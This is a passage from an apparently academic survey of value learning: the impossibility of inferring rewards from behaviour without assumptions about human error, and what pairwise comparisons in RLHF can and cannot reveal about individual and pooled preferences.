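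Observing the woman in other restaurants doesn't help, although it would remove some of the ambiguity about a rational agent's goals. A cake hater who always picks the worst option will do so elsewhere too. To get further, the learner needs to know which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

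### The cost of choosing the wrong reward function

A helper who doesn't know what the woman wants might at least hope to find a safe course of action. *Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of the best available one:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi,$$

where $V_R^\pi$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under $R$ and $V_R^*$ is the highest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. For every policy $\pi$,

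$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. In the restaurant, the worst regret is 2, from bringing fruit to the cake lover or cake to the cake hater. A helper who always brings cake risks a regret of 2. A helper who tosses a coin has a regret of 1 in either case, which is half the maximum, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

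To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and its negative. A policy's regret under the original function is how far its value falls below the best policy's, and its regret under the negative is how far that same value is above the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

The bound is for the worst case, and it doesn't assume that a person is more likely to like everything she chooses than to hate it. A helper with good reason to think some pairs improbable could expect to do much better.

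### Why simple explanations don't settle the matter

Scientists also face explanations that no observation can separate, and they usually prefer the simplest, which is called Occam's razor. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to refute this theory, because it adds angels for no benefit, and an engineer who believed it would build the same satellites. The choice matters more with preferences, because a helper should treat the cake lover and the cake hater in opposite ways even though they order the same dinners.

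Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. In the corresponding prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. They then construct three *degenerate* pairs out of the policy itself:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
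- a greedy planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- the greedy pair reversed, so that the planner picks the lowest reward and the person's actual choices earn −1.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. Each degenerate pair is only slightly longer than a program for the policy, so all three are close to the minimum length.

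Reversing a sensible pair also adds almost no complexity. For any planner $p$, the reversed planner $-p$ is given by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the reversed planner with the reversed reward function produces the same behaviour. If the two minus signs take five bits, the prior favours the original pair by 32 to 1, which leaves a probability of about 3% that the person's values are the exact opposite of $R$. Further observation never changes these odds, because the two pairs make the same predictions.

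The argument's remaining claim is that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about who is being irrational and when, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much such effects distort each decision. A degenerate pair doesn't need this detail because it treats every action as perfect or every action as a failure.

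### How strong the simplicity argument is

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, defined as those that can briefly express the operations in their constructions. Part of the result therefore follows almost directly from the definition. The definition isn't arbitrary, though, since picking the action with the highest reward takes a few lines in any ordinary language.

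The strength of this result depends on how close the degenerate pairs are to the minimum complexity. If they are within 10 bits of it, simplicity can favour a better pair over them by a factor of at most about 1,000. If they are only within 100 bits, the factor could be $10^{30}$, and simplicity might be enough to settle the matter. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted the paper in 2018, published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer raised this problem and asked for upper bounds on the constant. The reviewer also thought that the assumption about the complexity of human biases needed more justification, but found the written response on that point convincing.

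The conjecture is still open to doubt. A brain produces a person's behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might work by representing what the person wants and then calculating, imperfectly, how to get it. A reasonable pair would then be among the simplest too. The intricacy of human biases doesn't count against this, because any program for the behaviour has to reproduce their effects. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence for the conjecture is that economists and philosophers have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and haven't found one, which is suggestive at most. Even if the conjecture is false, the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the best one. If the difference is a few bits, simplicity alone can't make a learner confident.

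Some people have suggested other kinds of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate pairs remain near the minimum complexity even when it includes a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

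A more promising approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She calls. She may want his money and be calculating the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the winning hand. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but examining her reasoning would distinguish them. However, an observer would then have to know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and these parts aren't labelled in her brain.

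### Goal inference with unlimited data

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a similar worry by 2015. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the *easy* problem because it leaves out all the practical difficulties, but he considers it wide open. The table would include everything the person would write in any circumstances, so even a complete archive of their writing would give a learner less information than the table.

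Christiano argues that a system that only has to match an expert can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert makes a better copy. But a system meant to do better than people has to distinguish the actions it should copy from those it should correct, which requires a model of their mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes, "it's the main affair." Ordinary training won't find the right error model, because it selects for accurate prediction, and a model with the wrong account of someone's mistakes can predict that person perfectly.

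In narrow domains a crude error model is good enough. Drivers going from one place to another are roughly rational, so one can treat their lapses as noise. Designing a city or running a company is different, because the consequences spread much further than anyone can plan for. Christiano doubts there is any simple principle to use instead. If one asks what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He also thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined.

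### When the model of error is slightly wrong

One could reply that the error model needn't be perfect. Psychologists know a good deal about human biases, and a mostly accurate model might let us infer people's values mostly correctly.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a plausible model goes wrong. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. Because she underestimated the work, she writes through the night and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and might delete her draft so that she can do it again.

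Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even tiny errors in the model can have large effects. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If a learner's assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function isn't guaranteed to be within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the probabilities of outcomes. A wrong value of $\beta$, which sets how noisy the person is, is harmless. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ when the truth is 1 infers differences in value half as large as the real ones, but ranks everything correctly.

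As with the patient's operation, the large errors depend on enormous rewards. In the route example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 could explain the agent's behaviour with rewards of 890.9 and −1,000 for the two steps of the long route. At the true discount factor, the long route is worth $890.9 - 900 = -9.1$, so a system acting on these rewards would take the direct route. If the learner knows that every step is worth between −10 and 10, the system chooses correctly. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions as a possible way around their results, but warn that the true reward function has to satisfy them. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors will be large.

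Skalse and Abate also prove that very different reward functions can lead to almost identical behaviour. If one woman orders cake 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a Boltzmann model implies that their preferences are opposite. A mistake would hardly matter to either of them here, but the distance scale doesn't reflect this because it ignores how strong preferences are.

The discounting model itself is probably wrong for people. Experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit afterwards is worth $30$. With $k = 1$, the plan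 to join and exercise is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ beforehand, so it beats going home, which is worth $0$. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises, a naive person joins but then goes home without exercising, and a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join.

Consider another sophisticated person, for whom exercise has a reward of −1 and no benefit. At the gym door, exercising is worth −1 to her as well. Both people stay at home, and if their choices were noisy, both would make the same mistakes equally often. Someone with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, and so without the inconsistency, would value the whole plan at 8.9 with the first person's rewards and at −1.9 with the second's. A helper who wanted to correct for the bias should get the first person to the gym and leave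 the second alone, but can't tell from their behaviour which is which. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a fixed end. Even a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts can't in general work out what the person would do without the bias.

Inferring goals is also difficult when people are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that someone's choices improve enough that their average loss from mistakes approaches zero, we can infer their preferred action in each state from their behaviour, but in general nothing about how they rank the other actions.

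Errors can also help a learner infer a person's goals if the learner knows which errors the person makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize is larger, so her path reveals nothing about the prizes. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more.

### Learning the errors from data

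If no hand-written error model is good enough, we might hope to learn the planner along with the reward function. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards, using a neural network to model the planner. They simulated 12 kinds of people: a perfectly rational one, two hyperbolic discounters, one who planned only a few steps ahead, one overconfident and one underconfident about where each move would lead, and a noisy version of each. They then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum possible true reward this earned.

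| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The planner is the same across tasks, and the rewards in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| The planner is the same across tasks and close to rational | 86.4% |
| The planner is the same across tasks, and nothing else | 2.6% |

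The last row shows what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. With nothing to rule out reversed or arbitrary pairs, the learned reward function was about as useful as a random one. Yet this learner predicted behaviour best. For the rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly in new grids, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-rational starting point. This is fairly direct evidence for Christiano's claim that predicting someone's behaviour better doesn't necessarily mean knowing more about what they want.

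Learning the biases did help once the learner had one of the extra assumptions. But the neural network planned imprecisely, which reduced the reward by more than its flexibility increased it. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, the learner earned 98% of the possible reward from the rational demonstrator, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation also did better on all the biased demonstrators without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. With some noisy demonstrators, it fell to 9%. Better networks might change these results, and the demonstrators were simulations with fairly tidy biases, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work on people.

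Assuming known rewards is sometimes realistic. In an interview with Shah, Daniel Filan pointed out that experimenters can pay people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does. Economists also use known goals to infer people's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that did this by assuming that a player who is serving wants to win the game. But someone's biases in a lottery or a game may not carry over to choosing a career. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks.

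### Shared judgements about mistakes

People seem to solve this problem all the time. When a drunk guest knocks over his friend's dresser, nobody concludes that he planned it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The main reply to the impossibility result, which they endorse, is that a learner could adopt these assumptions too.

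One such assumption is that preferences should be logically consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But as Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, nobody minds that he prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. Applying the rule therefore requires judging which circumstances may legitimately change a preference.

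Another assumption is that people are right when they express regret. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong considers someone who avoids a sword and then says that they wanted it. If the statement is true, the person's planner works against their goals. A planner that is competent at getting swords but incompetent at expressing preferences would also fit the behaviour, but it is more complex, and over many repetitions simplicity begins to favour the right answer. Occam's razor works again once we make a single assumption about speech. Armstrong adds that observation can't show such an assumption to be correct or incorrect.

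Human agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which gamble was the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may therefore be enough to interpret the drunk guest's behaviour, but not to settle the contested cases where people would most like help.

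### Regret, advice and excuses in writing

If a learner could take people's written regrets, excuses and warnings at face value, they would give it much of the error model that behaviour alone can't provide. For example, the first gym-goer might write that she wishes she could make herself go, while the second might write that she doesn't see the point.

Formally, though, writing is behaviour, so the theorem covers it. Suppose the woman in the restaurant keeps a diary, and a learner assumes that people write a regretful line after 30% of the desserts they would rather not have eaten and 5% of those they were glad to have eaten. Each regretful line counts six to one in favour of her not wanting the cake. Another learner swaps the two rates, on the theory that a little guilt is part of the pleasure of cake, so it counts the same line six to one in favour of her wanting it. A longer diary makes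 both learners more certain, but they still disagree.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) makes the same point about all human literature. One of the simplest explanations of everything people write is that they are always rational and that their sentences are *speech acts*, which serve some purpose, like a dishonest politician's promises. Adding every other human's behaviour to the data doesn't rule this out.

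Armstrong nevertheless describes an optimistic scenario, in which someone gives the learner a few labelled examples, such as a description of anchoring with the label "bias". If the learner generalises from them as people would, it gains a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then refine that idea by reading psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about preferences, so a few assumptions would let it learn from a vast amount of text. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong thinks anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias, so a learner might group it with tastes. It would then misread the psychology papers too, and more intelligence wouldn't correct the error.

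The theorems don't settle which scenario is closer to the truth, which is an empirical question. They show that a learner can't get its first assumption from the text, but not how little it needs to assume. Whether large models acquire what they need from their training is part of the later dispute about scale.

Different kinds of remark have different weaknesses, so a learner can check them against each other. A man who blames drink for what he said has a motive to disown something he meant, while a stranger who advises readers not to shop for food when hungry has no such motive, although she may recommend whatever is respectable. If diarists, advisers and novelists all treat hunger as a source of bad decisions, the simplest explanation is that it is one, unless they all share the same distortion. In the discussion of *Learning human preferences*, one participant proposed a similar comparison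 between what people do and what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such a difference must come from a bias in at least one of the two. The participant thought that a learner would still need some labels to tell which was biased, but perhaps far fewer.

A system that can interact with people can also learn from how they respond to deliberate changes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adapts techniques for tampering with rewards into a way of diagnosing a user's hidden bias from those responses. A system that learns only from an archive can't run such tests, so it depends on experiments that other people happened to write down.

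## Proofs about inferring values from pairwise comparisons

One can ask people which of two things they prefer instead of observing what they do, as developers do on a large scale when they train chatbots by RLHF. Questions can cover outcomes that a person has never had the chance to choose between, so the answers can reveal some things about their values that their behaviour does not. In the proofs below, scores or reward functions represent people's values, and the learner has unlimited answers unless stated otherwise.

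### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of this work assumes the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This is noisy rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. A learner that knows how often a woman picks A can calculate the difference between her scores, but not the scores themselves, because scores of 104 and 103 would produce the same answers as 4 and 3. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state more generally that only differences in reward are identifiable from comparisons. Comparisons can also show that the model is wrong. Under the model, someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, should prefer A to C 88% of the time, and we can check whether she does.

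In RLHF, people compare answers to the same question, so the unknown constant can differ from one question to the next. A learner might find that one condolence letter is 1 point better than another and still not know whether either is good enough to send. A comment such as "both of these are awful" would help, and ordinary text contains many such comments.

The scale of the scores is also unknown if the learner doesn't know $\beta$. This is harmless for one person, as it was with observed behaviour, but not when a learner adds up the scores of several people.

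### Comparing courses of action

People can compare whole courses of events as well as single answers. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete courses of events that begin at a possible starting point determine the reward function up to changes in the rewards of steps that can never occur and potential shaping that treats all starting points alike. These comparisons would resolve the case of the patient whose choices were consistent with preferring a failed operation, because she could say that she would rather be cured. They wouldn't distinguish the two students who enrolled on the same degree, because the degree has the same total value for both.

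Comparisons of fragments can tell the students apart. A student who is indifferent to admission would choose admission alone over nothing half the time. If admission were instead worth 4.5 to her, as the first step is under the shaped reward function in the route example, she would choose it 99% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every step that can occur.

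As with observed behaviour, the learner needs noise in people's answers to work out how strong a preference is. If people answer without noise, the learner can use comparisons between gambles instead. Suppose a drug is worth 4 to a patient and a failed operation is worth 0. If she is indifferent between the drug and an operation with a 50% chance of success, a successful operation must be worth 8 to her.

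Ordinary text contains some of this information. People write that getting into university was better than graduating, and occasionally say what risks they would take to be rid of an illness. But they rarely repeat a comparison often enough to measure their consistency, so most written comparisons show which of two things a person values more, but not how much more.

### Three failures of the partial-return model

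Researchers usually assume that people judge a segment of behaviour by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that comparisons made this way can fail to determine even which policies are optimal. They describe three cases.

**Answers without noise.** Suppose a risky action wins or loses with equal probability, losing is worth −10, and a safe action is worth 0. People rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether winning is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average if winning is worth 9, and 0.5 if it is worth 11, so these rankings don't show whether to take the risk.

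When a task can end sooner or later, adding the same number of points to every step can change which behaviour is best. A traveller who loses a point with every step wants to arrive quickly, but if every step earns 2 points more, the traveller gains a point each time and never wants to arrive. The datasets that Knox and colleagues consider can't reveal this change, because they compare segments of equal length. Both totals rise by the same amount, so the answers stay the same. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by also allowing comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

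Comparisons between segments of a single step contain no information about discounting. In the route example, they could reveal that the three steps are worth 0, 1 and 0.6, but not whether to take the long route, which depends on the discount factor. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use single-step segments, treating each answer as one step.

They propose that people instead judge a segment by its *regret*, or how far the actions in it fall short of the best ones available. For example, a car speeding towards a wall has lost no points yet, while one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape has lost some. The partial-return model therefore favours the speeding car, but most people would prefer the driving that avoided the crash. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret determine the optimal policies in all three cases. They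 also collected comparisons from people in a simple delivery game, and the regret model predicted these better than the partial-return model did.

The regret model assumes that people recognise the best course of action when they see it. This assumption is least plausible for the decisions they most need help with. A learner that reads ordinary text would also have to work out whether praise refers to a decision or to its result. Writers sometimes make this clear, for example by saying that an operation failed but was still the right choice.

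### What an even split can mean

Developers usually pool answers from many people, which adds ambiguities beyond those in a single person's answers. Suppose half the answers favour A and half favour B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that would produce this split. People might waver between the options, belong to two opposed camps, or have no preference but choose because the form requires it.

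| Situation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With one anonymous answer per person, the learner's only information is that half the answers favour each option. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these answers determine the average leaning towards A or B and nothing else about the disagreement. Mixtures of the three situations are also possible. If 70% of answers favour A, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time, but one person asked twice might give different answers anywhere from 0% to 42% of the time.

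Asking the same people again shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. Each person's leaning can be measured from −1 (always picks B) to 1 (always picks A). The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which the same person answers differently when asked again, is exactly half the variance of these leanings. But repeated answers can't distinguish people who waver from people with no preference unless the form lets them decline to choose.

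The right response differs in each situation. A developer might average out the answers of people who waver, offer the two camps different answers, and ask people without a preference what else they need to know. In simulations where anonymous answers were equally probable in all three situations, a rule that used only these answers chose the right response little better than chance. A rule that also had, for each question, up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the option to decline chose reliably. Saravanan and colleagues built the simulations to match their theorems, so the results are better evidence about the amount of data needed than about real people.

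The proof also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know her leaning. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent would look like a member of a camp. This is a problem for text, because people often return to a subject and usually know what they wrote before. People without a preference are also probably underrepresented in text because they have little reason to write anything, though some do write remarks like "I don't mind either way".

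### When votes hide how strongly people care

Suppose 60 people slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them while B is worth 0. The other 40 strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them while A is worth 0. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, A wins by 60 votes to 40. But averaged over all 100 people, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 4.

If B had been worth only 1 to the 40 people, the votes would have been the same, but A would have been better on average, by 0.6 to 0.4. Repeating the vote wouldn't help, because everyone would vote the same way again. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that for this reason no method can always rank options by average utility from such comparisons. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its mostly well-off users to say less about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for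 low-income students. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

Noise in one person's answers reveals how strongly they prefer A to B, but pooled answers from many people still don't reveal which option is better on average. With $\beta = 1$, the 60 people pick A 73% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so A gets 43.9% of the votes. A would get the same share if 23.2% of people preferred it by 10 points and the rest preferred B by 1 point. But A would then be better on average by about 1.6 points, whereas in the original population B is better by 3.4. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking by average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of how preferences lead to answers.

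Average utility may not be the right target, because a small group with extreme preferences might dominate it, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. But the alternatives tend to require even more information. Many sets of scores can fit the same comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a rule for combining people's scores gives the same ranking for all of them only if it is a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added. For example, a rule that favours the worst-off person depends on who that is. We can't learn this from comparisons, because someone with scores of 1 and 0 gives the same answers as someone with scores of 101 and 100, but we might learn it from written accounts of people's lives.

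### Hidden context and Borda count

Anonymous comparisons don't determine average utility, but developers can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but that the learner doesn't see, such as who is answering or what instructions they received. They prove that when hidden context is present and every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the other options.

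The scores fit best when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

With only two options, the Borda count picks the majority's choice. A third option can change the result. Suppose the 60 people rank the options A, B, C and the 40 people rank them B, C, A.

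| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work on learned voting rules, lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. B is also better on average if the 40 people care ten times as much as the 60, but its agreement with the fitted scores is a coincidence, because the scores would put B first even if everyone's preferences were equally mild.

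Nobody changed their mind about A and B when C was added to the list, so the learned ranking depends partly on which options the developers chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then changed how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. For half of the affected questions, they needed to move less than a quarter of the appearances from one option to another.

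Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with hidden context, the fitted scores rank options correctly by average utility if the hidden variation is independent and follows the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. These conditions might hold for annotators who are sometimes tired, but they don't hold in the Pell Grant case, where the variation is concentrated on one piece of information.

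They also found effects of hidden context in a public dataset for training chatbots. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the combined data didn't include which standard they had used for each pair. The researchers tested the fitted scores on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Scores fitted to the harmlessness data were higher for the harmful answer on 4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25% for scores fitted to the combined data. Recording the annotators' instructions with each judgment would remove this ambiguity. In ordinary text, a reader can sometimes infer a writer's standard from the setting, since restaurant reviewers and hygiene inspectors judge the same kitchen by different criteria.

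### Several answers from each person

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility a developer can lose by collecting one answer per person. They assume that people have utilities between 0 and 1 and answer according to their own Bradley-Terry models. They prove that when $\beta$ is large, every method has some population for which it achieves only about $2/\beta$ of the best possible average utility, which is a fifth when $\beta = 10$. Standard RLHF can achieve about half that share, and its worst-case loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a vote, achieves the best possible guarantee. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

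Repeated answers remove the barrier. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the fact that if someone picks A with probability $p$, the difference between her utilities is

$$u_A - u_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $p^k$ is the probability that $k$ answers all favour A. With one answer per person, we can estimate only the first term, the margin of the vote. With $d$ answers per person, we can estimate the first $d$ terms and average them over the population. The remaining error shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of answers needed from each person grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

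Existing data don't meet even this modest requirement. The theorem needs repeated votes by one user on the same pair of models for the same task. Aiyer and Shao cite a 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers. It contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes per user on average.

Strong preferences are also hard to measure by repeating a question. Someone who prefers B by 10 points, with $\beta = 1$, picks A about once in 22,000 answers. After a few dozen answers, she would probably look the same as someone who prefers B by 6 points. A written statement could be far more informative, for example if a student wrote that she couldn't have gone to college without the Pell Grant. But people exaggerate, and they would have more reason to do so if they knew a system gave more weight to strong feelings.

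Adding up preferences is also difficult because comparing the intensity of one person's preferences with another's requires an assumption about noise. Aiyer and Shao assume that the learner knows $\beta$ and that it is the same for everyone. Someone who picks A 88% of the time might prefer it by 2 points and have $\beta = 1$, or prefer it by 1 point and answer more carefully, with $\beta = 2$. The learner cannot distinguish these cases, however many comparisons it sees.

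Some partial corrections need less data. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two answers to the same person lets a learner estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for that variation. To find the average reward, they suggest learning a separate reward function for each type of person and averaging these, which requires knowing who belongs to which type. Text can link many remarks to one writer, as in letters, diaries and forum accounts, but it rarely contains the same person's answers to a fixed set of comparisons.

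Another possible source of information is the time people take to answer, since they tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) found that response times helped a model adapt to new people. The paper describes adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only a simple one-layer network with a particular structure. Under the paper's Bradley-Terry assumptions, enough varied choices by one person would determine her weights. Ordinary text also almost never records response times.

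### Anchor labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, so that a learner could represent disagreement. A common version is the Gaussian reward model, which gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons don't determine these numbers. If two answers have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that people prefer the first 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers gives the same prediction, and so does adding a constant to both means. A large standard deviation therefore needn't mean that people disagree much.

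Fang and colleagues prove that two *anchor labels* per answer are enough to determine its mean and standard deviation. Each label records whether the answer is above a quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If half of an answer's ratings are at least "good", its mean is 1. If 84% are at least "acceptable", then 0 lies one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% are at least "acceptable", the standard deviation is 2, and opinion is more divided. The learner needs enough ratings to estimate these percentages.

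The method improved results on four datasets with divided preferences, but the anchor labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the tests provide little evidence about whether people share thresholds. If a strict reviewer says "good" where a generous one says "excellent", part of the measured disagreement is only a difference in standards. The Gaussian model also treats the scores of two answers, A and B, as independent, which is wrong when the people who like A most like B least.

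Anchor labels are probably the easiest of these repairs to find in ordinary text. Reviews contain star ratings, and people often describe things as passable, excellent or a waste of money. A learner could estimate how strict a reviewer is from her other reviews if it could assume something about the quality of what she reviewed.

### When one score cannot fit everyone

Sometimes no single set of scores fits the pooled answers. Suppose three equally large groups rank three options. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each group's ranking is consistent, but a single set of scores matching these majorities would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

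Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with what a reward model can distinguish. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then computes a score from it. If A and C have the same representation, they must receive the same score, so the model predicts an even split between them even though two-thirds of people prefer C. If all three answers have different representations, the model can distinguish them, but no score can fit the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess error is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the error from differences the representation misses, and the second is the error that no score could avoid given the distinctions the representation does make. As the representation makes finer distinctions, the first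 part tends to shrink and the second to grow.

They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse. In tests on ratings of jokes and sushi and on comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for representations of intermediate size. But with unlimited data and no restriction on the score, a richer representation can't raise the lowest possible total error, because the score doesn't have to use every distinction the representation makes. In the three-option example, that minimum is the same whether or not the model distinguishes A from C. The higher error of the largest representations in the tests presumably came from limited data or from the way the scores were fitted or restricted.

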